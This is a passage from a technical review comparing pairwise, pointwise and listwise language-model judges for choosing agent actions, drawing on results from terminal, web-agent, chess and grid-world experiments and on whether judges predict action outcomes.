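| GPT-4o | No | 85.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 87.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 76.5 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 80.0 | 4.0 |

On RewardBench, however, GPT-4o was more accurate without an explanation. Xu and colleagues saw a larger rise in contradictions. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned first, swapping the answers changed fewer verdicts, but contradictions among the three closest models rose from 68 to 153. One possible reason is that reasoning made the judge more certain of each verdict. If it firmly chose a different answer in each order, the average was close to 50 percent and counted as a tie. Even without the tie band, though, cycles rose from 23 to 47.

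Feng and colleagues found stronger support for consistency as a measure of quality. They had 13 models compare, in pairs, six answers to each of 650 questions. They measured inconsistency by the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order of the answers, and by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a ranking, with ties allowed. More consistent models did better on two tests of judging accuracy, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.89.

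This result doesn't conflict with ELSPR. Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so consistency can help someone choose between models. But making a given model more consistent may not fix the mistakes that matter.

### The argument that close pairs matter little

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that the usual measures make judges look worse than they are. Most contradictions occur between items of similar quality, where a wrong verdict does little harm to the overall ranking.

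Their argument uses the Bradley-Terry model. If the hidden values of two items differ by Δ, reversing a verdict changes its log-likelihood, a measure of how well it fits the model, by exactly |Δ|. On the booking page, Δ is 0.36 for A and B but 3.04 for A and D. Preferring D to A is therefore much stronger evidence of a bad judge than preferring B to A, but a measure that counts every reversal equally does not reflect this difference.

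Brocai and Becker first simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60 percent of pairs. The judges whose mistakes fell mainly on pairs of widely separated items recovered the human ranking much less accurately than the others. Brocai and Becker then had six models rank 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays by quality. The table gives results for four of the models on the school texts. A contradiction here means that A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie.

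| Judge | Same verdict in both orders (%) | Contradictory triples (%) | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 22 | 27.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78 | 9.9 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80 | 9.5 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 7.8 | 0.83 |

Gemma-3-4B changed most of its verdicts when the two texts swapped places, but it ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano. At the reported precision, none of the six models produced a cycle made up entirely of wins. Across both sets of texts, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on widely separated pairs, but at only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

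The evidence against other measures is weaker. The rate of contradictions correlated with accuracy at −0.61, so judges with fewer contradictions tended to rank better. This correlation was not statistically significant, but Brocai and Becker acknowledge that a test with only 12 data points could easily miss a moderate relationship. They also accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve.

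### When contradictions cost an agent

The argument about close pairs also applies to an agent making a single choice. Choosing B instead of A lowers the chance of a correct booking by only 0.08. But an agent differs from someone ranking 200 texts in several ways.

Ranking a few candidate actions leaves fewer comparisons to average. In a full set of comparisons among 200 texts, each text is compared with 199 others, so isolated mistakes largely cancel out. With four candidate clicks, each is compared with only three others, so one wrong judgment can decide the winner.

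The agent also makes many choices in a row, so giving up 0.02 at each of ten steps lowers the chance of success by about 0.20. Its candidates usually come from one model, which makes them harder to tell apart. Feng and colleagues found roughly 200 percent more inconsistency when all six answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash than when they came from six models of varying ability.

Clicks that look similar to the judge may also have very different values. C and A could both seem like reasonable next steps, even though choosing C halves the chance of success. Brocai and Becker rank texts by human judgments of qualities visible on the page, while the value of a click depends partly on what the website does next.

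Cycles can also trap an agent that switches whenever a stored option beats its current one. It would leave A for C, C for B, and B for A, reloading the page each time. A limit on backtracking would end the loop, but the agent would be left with whichever option it held when it reached the limit.

To measure how much this matters, experimenters could reuse the saved web pages and measured success rates proposed for the test of planners. A judge would compare each pair of clicks 20 times in each order, to separate accidental cycles from persistent ones. From the same verdicts, the program would then choose clicks with and without a remedy, such as adding the probabilities from both orders. If Brocai and Becker are right, removing contradictions between close clicks would barely change the average success rate of the chosen clicks. A clear improvement would mean that the contradictions had been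 obscuring useful information about action values.

The same pages could test the effect of other options. The program would add a fifth click to the list on half of the trials and repeat the original list on the other half. The difference in reversals between the two halves would separate the new option's influence from chance, and the measured success rates would show whether the new option moved the judge closer to the right order.

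## Which format picks better actions

Biases and contradictions matter to an agent only if they change the action it takes, so the most direct way to compare the formats is to run the same agent with each one and count the tasks it completes. Kang and colleagues did this for all three formats, using each to evaluate candidate next actions.

### Three formats in a terminal

The agent was TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that works by typing commands. It attempted 98 tasks from TerminalBench-Lite, a test that covers areas such as software engineering, security and data processing. At each step, the model proposed eight commands, then acted as judge and chose one before any were run. The judge received the task, the history and the commands, but not the reasoning behind them, so a confident explanation could not affect its choice.

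The listwise judge read all eight commands and picked the best. The pointwise judge gave each command a score from 0 to 10. The pairwise judge rated two commands at a time and picked a winner, and the program combined the results using V1's weighted win rate. To reduce the number of calls, the program arranged the commands in a random ring, compared neighbors, and then compared the four leaders with all the others. This took 22 to 25 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

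The program ran every task three times, so each percentage is a share of 294 runs.

| How the program chose among eight commands | Runs solved | Success (%) | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice, one command per step | 147 | 50.00 | 68 |
| First valid command | 146 | 49.66 | 65 |
| Listwise | 150 | 51.02 | 66 |
| Pointwise | 154 | 52.38 | 66 |
| Pairwise | 161 | 54.76 | 70 |
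| Listwise, with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 200 | 68.03 | 79 |

Proposing eight commands did not improve results by itself, as the second row shows. Pairwise judging solved 7 more runs than pointwise and 11 more than listwise. The order was the same with four commands per step, where pairwise solved 160 runs, pointwise 155 and listwise 145.

The choice of judge mattered much more than the format. Replacing the small listwise judge with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 50 runs. A capable judge can evidently choose well from a list of eight, so the small judge's poor result does not show that the listwise format is bad. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was expensive, Kang and colleagues used it only with the listwise format, and it might have done even better with pairs.

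### Eleven runs in 294

If all the runs were independent, the difference between two formats would have a standard error of about 4 points. The comparison is more precise than that because every format was used on the same tasks. To account for this, Kang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 98 tasks, keeping each task's three runs together. Pairwise judging improved on the agent without a judge by 4.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.7 to 10.2. Because the interval includes zero, even that gain could be due to chance.

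The interval implies a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the differences between formats are equally uncertain, the pairwise format's 2.4-point lead over pointwise is less than one standard error, and its lead over listwise is about 1.3 standard errors. Neither lead is good evidence of a real difference. It would take about 530 tasks, each run three times, for a 2.4-point lead to be twice its standard error.

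Another of their experiments shows how much the results can change for no obvious reason. A judge that had learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons solved 168 runs when it judged each pair once, but only 157 when it judged each pair five times. Repeating the judgments should not have made the results worse, yet the drop of 11 runs was as large as the pairwise format's lead over listwise.

### Writing less, reading more

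The pairwise judge also wrote about 18 times as much as the pointwise one, partly because of the prompts. The pairwise judge had to identify the unmet requirement, cite evidence, predict what each command would do and contrast the two, in 45 to 160 tokens. The listwise and pointwise judges each had at most 30 words for a reason, and the pointwise judge had another 40 for a prediction. The pointwise prompt also set limits that the others lacked, such as a maximum score of 3 for needlessly repeating a test. The experiment therefore varied the instructions along with the format.

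To test whether the writing mattered, Kang and colleagues had a pairwise judge answer with a single token, A or B, and averaged the probabilities it gave the two letters. The figures are percentages of runs solved with eight commands per step.

| Size of agent and judge | No judge | Pairwise with reasoning | Pairwise, one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 38.8 | 41.5 | 38.1 |
| 9B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 56.1 |
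| 27B | 71.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |

At 9B, the one-token judge wrote much less than the pointwise judge and still solved 11 more runs, so longer output cannot fully explain the pairwise lead at that size. With only four commands at 9B, however, the two solved the same number of runs. The one-token judge also did worse than the reasoning judge at 4B and 27B. The comparison of all three formats covered only the 9B model.

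The one-token judge had another advantage because the program used its probabilities. The pointwise judge gave one whole number per command, without the averaging over possible scores that had often helped with chat replies.

Short answers also do little to reduce the input a judge has to process. For the judge that learned from GPT-5.6 Sol, a typical comparison prompt was about 6,500 tokens, so two dozen comparisons required processing roughly 150,000 input tokens at every step. With the untrained 9B judge, one-token answers cut the whole system's output by 63 percent but its estimated cost by only 21 percent.

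### How a judge can look accurate and choose badly

People often check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted ones across many tasks. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows why a good result on that check can be misleading. Suppose two judges score a pair of clicks on each of three booking pages:

| Page | Click | True chance | First judge | Second judge |
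|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form nearly complete | Better | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Form nearly complete | Worse | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Form half complete | Better | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Form half complete | Worse | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Wrong restaurant | Better | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Wrong restaurant | Worse | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The first judge's scores correlate with the true chances at 0.99 and the second's at 0.94, because the pages differ from each other much more than the clicks on any one page do. Either judge could therefore help a search decide which page to return to. But neither helps an agent choose a click. The first gives both clicks on each page the same score, so the agent has to choose at random, and the second always scores the worse click higher.

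Landesberg separates the two abilities by subtracting each prompt's average score from its candidates' scores, once for the judge's scores and once for the trusted scores. The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between the two sets of differences, and it is −1 for the second judge above.

A second measure, recovery, expresses how much of the possible gain the judge's choices achieve:

recovery = (value of judge's choice − value of random choice) / (value of best choice − value of random choice)

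Averaged over the three pages, the best clicks are worth 0.567 and random clicks 0.517. The first judge's choices are also worth 0.517, so its recovery is zero. The second judge's choices are worth 0.467, a recovery of −100 percent.

Landesberg applied both measures to GPT-5, which scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation with the reference scores of 0.47 overall but 0.27 within prompts. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67 percent of pairs tied. Recovery was 21 percent. GPT-5 picked the best reply 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

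An agent usually chooses among similar candidates, because one model proposes them all. Landesberg tested this case in a pilot with 24 prompts and four replies from a single model. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had an overall correlation of 0.70 with a stronger model's scores, but its recovery was 2 percent. With so few prompts, the exact recovery figure means little, but a high overall correlation clearly did not guarantee good choices. Adding a deliberately unhelpful reply to each set raised the correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67 percent, although the judge was no better at telling similar replies apart.

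### What pairs recover, and when they do not

Comparing replies directly might help if ties are the problem. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of replies that it had also scored separately. Ties fell from 60 to 4 percent, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent, though 500 easy pairs that included an unhelpful reply somewhat inflate both recovery figures. The result for the 3,662 pairs that tied on GPT-5's scores but not on the reference scores is more telling. GPT-5 preferred the better reply in about 78 percent of these pairs when it compared them directly, so it could often tell which reply was better even when it had scored both the same.

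That test involved choosing between two replies. Landesberg also ran smaller tests with four replies, in which the judge compared all six pairs. The table gives recovery in percent. For the last column, the program made only four comparisons per prompt, so that it used about as many tokens as scoring.

| Judge | Prompts | Score each reply | Compare all six pairs | Compare four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
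| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2 | 12.3 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8 | 68.6 | 73.2 |

Scoring did better with both judges, even though comparing every pair used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, however. GPT-5's recovery from scores was 79.8 percent here but 21 percent in the main test, so the choice of prompts and replies may matter more than the format. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, comparisons did better, with a recovery of 51 percent against 21 percent for scores. But almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory.

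Averaging repeated scores reduces ties in pointwise judging. In a sample of 500 prompts, the top score tied on 99 percent before averaging. Scoring each reply five times and averaging reduced this to 29 percent and raised accuracy from 48.4 to 51.4 percent. Rescoring only the two leading replies, and only when their scores were close, achieved nearly the same accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. Adjusting the scores to match the reference scale had almost no effect on recovery, because an adjustment that preserves the order of the replies cannot change which one comes first.

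A program can also score first and compare afterward. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) describes a web agent that scores actions by whether the current page allows them, then has a model compare or rank the shortlist. With eight clicks and a shortlist of three, scoring every click and comparing the shortlist in pairs would take 11 calls, instead of the 28 needed to compare all eight in pairs. The program would still miss the best click if that click scored too low to make the shortlist.

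### Trained judges for web agents

Two judges built for web agents use different formats. Web-Shepherd, which Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, trained on about 40,000 preference pairs, scores one action at a time. It first writes a checklist for the task. For the restaurant booking, the list might be "party of four", "Friday at 7:00 pm" and "booking confirmed". The judge then considers an action and gives each item a probability of being done, in progress or not done. The action's score is the average over the items of

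P(done) + 0.5 × P(in progress)

If opening the party-size menu gave the first item a 0.1 chance of being done and a 0.8 chance of being in progress, that item would contribute 0.5.

Kim and colleagues tested the judge on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites. At each step, a model proposed five actions and the agent took the one with the highest score. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

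| Judge | GPT-4o-mini proposes | GPT-4o proposes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.8 | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 24.2 | 26.7 |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.1 | 37.0 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.5 | 39.4 |

Every judge in the table scored actions separately, so format doesn't explain the range from 15.8 to 34.5 percent. With an untrained judge, adding the checklist led to 14 more completed tasks, and using a trained judge added another 17. A poor judge gave worse results than no judge. The training method also mattered. A version that Kim and colleagues trained on the same data with the Bradley-Terry objective also scored one action at a time, but it was less accurate, especially on unfamiliar sites.

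WebArbiter is a judge that compares two actions and explains its choice. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained several models on 10,000 of WebArbiter's comparisons and tested them on WebPRMBench, which measures whether a judge prefers a known good action to rejected ones. The paper also used some of the judges to guide agents on WebArena-Lite, where the judges chose among five actions by knockout. The first two columns of figures show accuracy on WebPRMBench, and the last two show the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over five websites.

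| Judge | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on whole sets | GPT-4o-mini proposes | GPT-4o proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd 8B, scoring | 59.6 | 33.1 | 34.3 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, comparing, no extra training | 76.7 | 48.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on WebArbiter's pairs | 80.5 | 57.4 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on WebArbiter's pairs | 84.5 | 64.6 | 32.9 | 38.2 |
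| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on Peng's pairs | 86.3 | 68.3 | 36.3 | 46.1 |

On the benchmark, comparing actions appears far better than scoring them. Web-Shepherd 8B was trained from Qwen3-8B, which was 17 points more accurate than Web-Shepherd when it compared actions without any special training. WebArbiter's training data therefore cannot explain most of its lead over Web-Shepherd. The format might explain it, but so might something about Web-Shepherd's training or the checklists it received. On WebArena tasks in Kim's benchmark, which supplied a reference checklist for each task, Web-Shepherd ranked the right action first at every step in 85 percent of tasks. On the WebArena part of WebPRMBench, it picked the right action only 44 percent of the time.

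Both agents, however, completed slightly fewer tasks with the judge trained on WebArbiter's pairs than with Web-Shepherd, about two fewer out of 165 for one agent and four fewer for the other. These differences are too small to show that scoring is better, and Peng and colleagues took Web-Shepherd's results from the WebArbiter paper rather than running it themselves. The results still show that a 25-point lead in judging pairs need not produce a better agent.

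Changing the training pairs while keeping the pairwise format gained 3.4 points with one agent and 8.0 with the other. Only 24 percent of WebArbiter's pairs had two actions of the same type that both used elements on the page. In many of the others, a judge could reject an action just because its button did not exist. Peng and colleagues raised the share to 75 percent by choosing wrong actions that used real elements, such as a nearby date in a calendar. When they checked 100 pairs from each set by hand, 30 of the supposedly wrong actions in WebArbiter's set were valid, compared with 12 in their own.

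### The question and the model

In Guan and Du's chess test, the wording of the question affected the choice among GPT-5.2's moves more than the format did. They also tried their questions, which cover five aspects of a candidate, in four other areas. The table shows the percentage correct in three of these areas, again for candidates from GPT-5.2. HMMT is a mathematics contest, and Humanity's Last Exam contains hard questions from many academic subjects.

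| Test | Five aspects, approve or reject each candidate | General question in pairs, asked five times | Five aspects in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT | 36.6 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.7 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Completing a legal chess move | 62.0 | 61.7 | 70.0 |

When both methods used the same aspects, comparing pairs of candidates beat approving candidates in all 15 combinations of three generating models and five tests. Guan and Du calculated confidence intervals for ten of these differences, and seven excluded zero. Comparing was also ahead in all ten tests where a small model judged its own candidates, a setup closer to the terminal experiment. These results favor pairs more consistently than any of the agent experiments do, though approval is a coarse score and the comparisons could use up to about four times as many input tokens.

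In nine of ten cases, however, pairwise comparisons of general quality did worse than single approvals on specific aspects. An engineer with a vague pairwise prompt might therefore gain more by making the question specific than by changing the format. If a study gives each format a different prompt, its results can easily reflect the prompts rather than the formats.

The best format also varies from model to model. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, tested 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1,313 prompts, each with one best reply among four. On average they found it 17.3 percent of the time by scoring, 19.7 percent by comparing pairs and 21.0 percent by ranking the list. Four of the larger models show how much the averages hide:

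| Judge | Pointwise (%) | Pairwise (%) | Listwise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 8.9 | 24.8 | 22.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 15.5 | 23.2 | 29.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.9 | 27.3 | 30.6 |

Scoring was best for five of the 13 models, ranking for five and comparing pairs for three. If the experiment had used only one of these models, any of the three formats could have come out best, depending on the model. Ranking also had severe position bias.

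All three averages are below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Some of the wrong replies may have been persuasive, but ties or unusable answers probably also counted as failures, since the smallest OLMo model scored only 1.7 percent with pairs. Wang and colleagues did better by having the model guess which instruction a reply was answering instead of judging the reply directly. They scored each reply by how closely the guess matched the real instruction, and this found the best reply 34.5 percent of the time. The method works best with long replies and does not suit most agents, because a single click gives too little information about the task.

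### What equal cost would mean

A fair test would use the same judge and criteria for every format and allow the same amount of reasoning. It would also make full use of each format's answers by averaging the possible scores for each action, adding up the probabilities from both orders of each pair, and shuffling the lists and combining the results. None of the agent experiments did all of this.

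Equal compute is hard to define because it depends on whether the program reuses its processing of the shared history. Suppose the task and history take 6,000 tokens and each of eight commands takes 250. The model then reads 6,500 tokens to compare two commands, 6,250 to score one and 8,000 to judge the full list. The table shows how many single scores or full lists the model could process with the compute for 24 comparisons, ignoring output tokens. The second row assumes this reuse, so it counts only the commands.

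| Accounting | Comparisons | Scores per command | Shuffled lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token read counts | 24 | 3 | 19 |
| Shared history is free | 24 | 6 | 6 |

The second way of counting doubles the number of scores and cuts the number of lists by two-thirds, so a test should report results under both. It should also report them at several budgets, because one format may improve with repetition while another stops improving early.

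The judges should come from several model families and sizes, and the agents should be tested on hundreds of tasks rather than 98. Each format needs its own set of attempts, because a different command leads to a different situation and different later choices. Pairing the results by task would remove some of the noise this creates.

Another test would help explain the outcome. The judge would see two commands together but score each separately, without naming a winner. If these scores picked commands as well as pairwise verdicts did, and both methods beat scoring each command alone, the benefit would come from seeing an alternative. If averaging repeated pointwise scores worked as well as both methods, chance or coarse scores would better explain the pairwise judge's seven-run lead in the terminal.

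## Whether the judgments track what actions lead to

A judge can rank the clicks on the booking page reliably only if it can predict what each one leads to. Opening the party-size menu (A) is the best first click because this site resets the time whenever the party size changes. Suppose the judge assigns equal probability to the reverse, that changing the time resets the party size. On that kind of site, A would be worth 0.62 and B 0.70, so the judge should value both clicks at 0.66. Whether it scores them equally or picks one at random, its choice between them is worth 0.66 in every format, averaged over the two kinds of site. A judge that correctly identified the kind of site would get 0.70.

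Examples like this support a fourth view, that the format matters less than how well the judge predicts consequences. Repeating or reordering comparisons can reduce random errors and position bias, but it cannot supply a fact about the website that the judge lacks. The terminal experiment fits this view, since a much stronger judge gained 50 runs while the largest difference between formats was 11. However, the format may still affect whether the judge uses knowledge it already has. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, identified its faulty assumption in a contest problem only when shown a conflicting answer.

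### Preferences and scores as rewards

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared preferences with scores by turning each into a reward. A separate agent then learned by trial and error to maximize that reward, without receiving the task's own reward. The judges were Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images, both far weaker than today's models.

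In the scoring version, the judge was given one observation, such as the code of a web page, and rated progress toward the goal from 0 to 5. In the preference version, it was given two observations and picked the one that showed more progress, or neither. The experimenters drew these observations at random from the attempts, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the preferences to give each observation a number.

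The experiments covered four kinds of task: five hard tasks from MiniWob, a set of short web tasks; Wordle, a word-guessing game; NetHack, a long dungeon game in which the player sees only part of the world; and MetaWorld, which involves controlling a simulated robot arm. Preferences were the only source of rewards that worked on all four. Direct scores did nearly as well on MiniWob but much worse on NetHack.

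This result does not isolate the effect of ranking versus scoring. One model was fitted to many preferences, which smooths out inconsistent verdicts, but the paper describes no fitting or averaging for the scores. In MetaWorld, the preference prompt also asked whether each of two images satisfied the task, not which was better, so each preference came from two separate verdicts, which is close to pointwise judging.

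### Recognizing progress without predicting it

Klissarov and colleagues also checked whether the preference-based rewards resembled a value function. As an agent learns, it forms its own estimates of state values. In three domains, the rewards correlated more strongly with estimates from late in training, when the agent played better, than with early ones. For Wordle, they also programmed a near-optimal player and measured its state values by playing many games, and the rewards correlated almost perfectly with those values.

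The preferences therefore behaved much as if they came from a skilled player's state values. This is evidence of an implicit value function, but a less skilled agent may need a different one, because an action's value depends on the policy the agent follows afterward. A correlation across many situations can also be high when the actions within each situation are ranked wrongly, as Landesberg's example showed. The paper reports these correlations only for preferences, so they don't show whether direct scores tracked the state values less closely.

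Eldrow, a variation on Wordle that changes the meaning of the colors marking right and wrong letters, gives better evidence for the fourth view. The preferences correlated very poorly with the optimal values in Eldrow, but adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the correlation. The judge and the format stayed the same, so the hints account for the improvement.

Other tests showed that language models were poor at linking actions to their effects. In one, the model was given an observation and an action, and had to pick the true next observation over a random one. In another, it was given two successive observations and had to pick the action that connected them. Guessing would be right half the time on either test, and the model did poorly on both. When it had to write the next observation, it was right 65 percent of the time on MiniWob, 28 percent on Wordle and never on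 NetHack. MiniWob is the easiest of the three to predict because the whole page is visible and responds the same way every time.

GPT-4o also attempted the tasks by choosing actions itself. Although it was a stronger model than the judges, it matched the preference-trained agents only on MiniWob. The judges could give useful rewards despite the poor predictions because they compared observations, not proposed actions. They only had to recognize progress after it happened, and the learning agent discovered by trial and error which actions produced it. A judge that ranks four clicks before the agent makes any of them has to predict the results itself. The advantage of preferences on NetHack is therefore weak evidence about how to rank candidate actions.

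### Giving the judge a prediction

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (September 2026) tests the value of such predictions while keeping the format fixed. A world model predicts the state an action will lead to. The experimenters found 7,730 pages in recorded browsing sessions where different runs had taken different actions. They trained a world model to describe the result of one action so that a second model could tell the real next page from the page that another action led to. The second model saw only the description and the two pages.

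On the booking page, "the list of party sizes is open" would identify the result of click A, but "the booking form is visible" would not, because it would also be true after click B. The trained world model's descriptions identified the right page 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for the same model before training. A model trained on the same data to reproduce the entire next page reached 47.8 percent, no better than guessing.

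The experimenters then added predictions to the prompts of pairwise judges and tested the judges on WebPRMBench, which has four rejected actions for each good one. All the judges in the table are versions of Qwen2.5-7B. WebWorld is an earlier world model that predicts the structure of the full page.

| Judge | Prediction in the prompt | Accuracy on pairs (%) | Accuracy on whole sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
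| No extra training | None | 77.6 | 42.8 |
| No extra training | WebWorld's full page | 75.6 | 51.5 |
| No extra training | Distinguishing description | 80.1 | 54.7 |
| Trained on preference pairs | None | 82.0 | 55.8 |
| Trained on preference pairs | WebWorld's full page | 85.5 | 67.6 |
| Trained on preference pairs | Distinguishing description | 89.4 | 72.7 |

The descriptions raised accuracy on whole sets by 12 points for the untrained judge and 17 for the trained one. But WebWorld's predictions made the untrained judge slightly less accurate on pairs. It still got more whole sets right, because its errors fell in fewer sets. The figures without predictions come from the earlier WebArbiter paper, so differences in how the two groups ran the test may account for part of the gains.

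Knowing that an action is good also doesn't measure its chance of success. The more direct test used GPT-4o as both agent and judge on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. The agent completed 23 tasks when it proposed one action at a time, 36 when it ranked five, and 47 when it also saw their predicted results. If the last two results are independent, the gain of 11 tasks is only about 1.4 standard errors. The paper did not test predictions with separate scores, so its results suggest that predictions help a pairwise judge but don't establish whether it matters if actions are compared or scored separately.

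The results of rejected actions are especially hard to predict because those actions never happen. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that language models misjudge the effects of actions that nobody took. In the board game Diplomacy, where all players move at once, an agent chose among candidate moves by having a model predict the resulting boards. The predictions helped mainly when the model knew the other players' orders. A booking agent has a similar problem if another customer may take the last table.

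A judge can also learn from the agent's past results. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B agent learned to state its confidence at each step, with a reward for matching the final outcome. Before training, steps from successful runs got higher confidence than steps from failed runs only about half the time. Training raised this to between 68 and 85 percent. But the agent learned mainly to recognize which tasks it would fail. It was still worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which is closer to choosing between actions.

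*Critic Experience Bank* (2026) leaves the judge unchanged and adds records of similar past actions to its prompt. Another language model labels those actions as productive or not after seeing how the run went, so labeling mistakes can affect the judge's later estimates.

### Knowledge, choices and outcomes

*Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the success rates of the tools a model preferred with those of alternatives in the same context. At 49 percent of decision points, the preferred tool had succeeded less often than an alternative. Better foresight would matter in these tasks because mistakes were hard to undo. Even after going back four steps, 76 percent of failed runs could not be recovered.

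Some of the 49 percent may be due to chance. If an agent tried clicks A and B ten times each, B would have more successes 27 percent of the time, even though A is better. A judge that correctly preferred A would then appear wrong.

A model can also have the right information and still choose badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, 2026) studied this in a small grid world where GPT-OSS-20B had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained probes, classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the values that best explain observed choices. In their version, the chance of a move is proportional to exp(g), where g is the inferred value of the state the move leads to.

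The belief-action gap is the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best action according to its beliefs. Suppose the booking agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that changing the party size resets the time, and a 20 percent chance of the reverse. The expected values are then

A: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.684

B: 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.636

If the agent clicks B, the belief-action gap is 0.048. Knowing which kind of site it was on would raise the value of its best choice from 0.684 to 0.70, a gain of 0.016. In this case the agent loses more by not using its knowledge than by lacking information.

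Okcu and colleagues analyzed 3,194 moves. Reasoning before each move reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268 on the scale of the inferred values, even though the probes' readings of the model's beliefs became less certain. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked when queried separately. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites a similar finding that most wrong actions by fast models follow a correct reading of the state.

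In another test, the experimenters fitted values to the network's internal activity. Values fitted to the model's own moves predicted 45.4 percent of those moves, while values fitted to an optimal planner's moves predicted 96.0 percent of the planner's. The network's activity therefore contained much of the information needed to move well, but this kind of probe can find information that the network does not use.

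The measured gaps are less certain. In states left out of the fitting, the inferred values predicted only 29.2 percent of the moves the model made without reasoning, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four directions. They predicted 45.2 percent of the moves it made with reasoning. Some of the gap may come from errors in the inferred values rather than from a mismatch between the model's moves and its actual values.

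The format may matter if a judge has knowledge it doesn't use, because seeing an alternative or reasoning longer could bring that knowledge into the decision. But added text can also mislead the judge. Okcu and colleagues inserted a claim into the model's reasoning that its second choice was correct. This made the second choice its favorite in 62.5 percent of cases, even when the model had been at least 95 percent sure of its eventual move.

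### Values and imperfect choices

Inferring values from choices requires an assumption about how the chooser makes mistakes. The booking agent proposes B 45 percent of the time and D 5 percent. If its proposals follow the exponential rule, D's value is ln(0.45 / 0.05) ≈ 2.2 below B's. But if the agent picks a click at random 20 percent of the time, random picks account for all of D's 5 percent, and D's value could be arbitrarily low.

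Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated language models' values and their decision-making mistakes together. Their method allows for random choices, short-sighted planning, giving less weight to later results, and a tendency to repeat the previous action. They applied it to three language models playing three games in which the player's earnings, a partner's earnings and the environment could conflict. In most tests, the models were told what to value.

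The joint method predicted choices in new scenarios better than the assumption that the models valued what their instructions said, even when the experimenters fitted the mistakes separately. It also did better than inferring values while assuming nearly perfect play. Estimates from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as the assumption that a model pursued its instructed values optimally.

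The models' choices in 15 simpler preference tests predicted their play in the games less well. Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in those tests, but almost none in the games. They also earned more for themselves in the final round than the tests predicted. Poor long-term planning cannot explain this, because no later rounds remained.

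A judge's ranking is also an answer to a direct question, so the values behind it may differ from those that guide the same model when it acts. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot uniquely separate values from mistakes. The method estimates what a model's choices tend to favor, which doesn't show whether those choices succeed. For example, a booking agent can consistently favor an action that fails.

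### Trying every action from the same state

The only direct way to check whether a judge predicts outcomes correctly is to try every action many times from the same saved state. Each run is called a rollout. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) explains that older planning programs used the same idea, continuing every candidate move with the same policy. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) specifies that the saved state has to include the history the agent can see and the number of steps it has left. The number of steps matters because an agent with only two left might have no time to correct a mistake.

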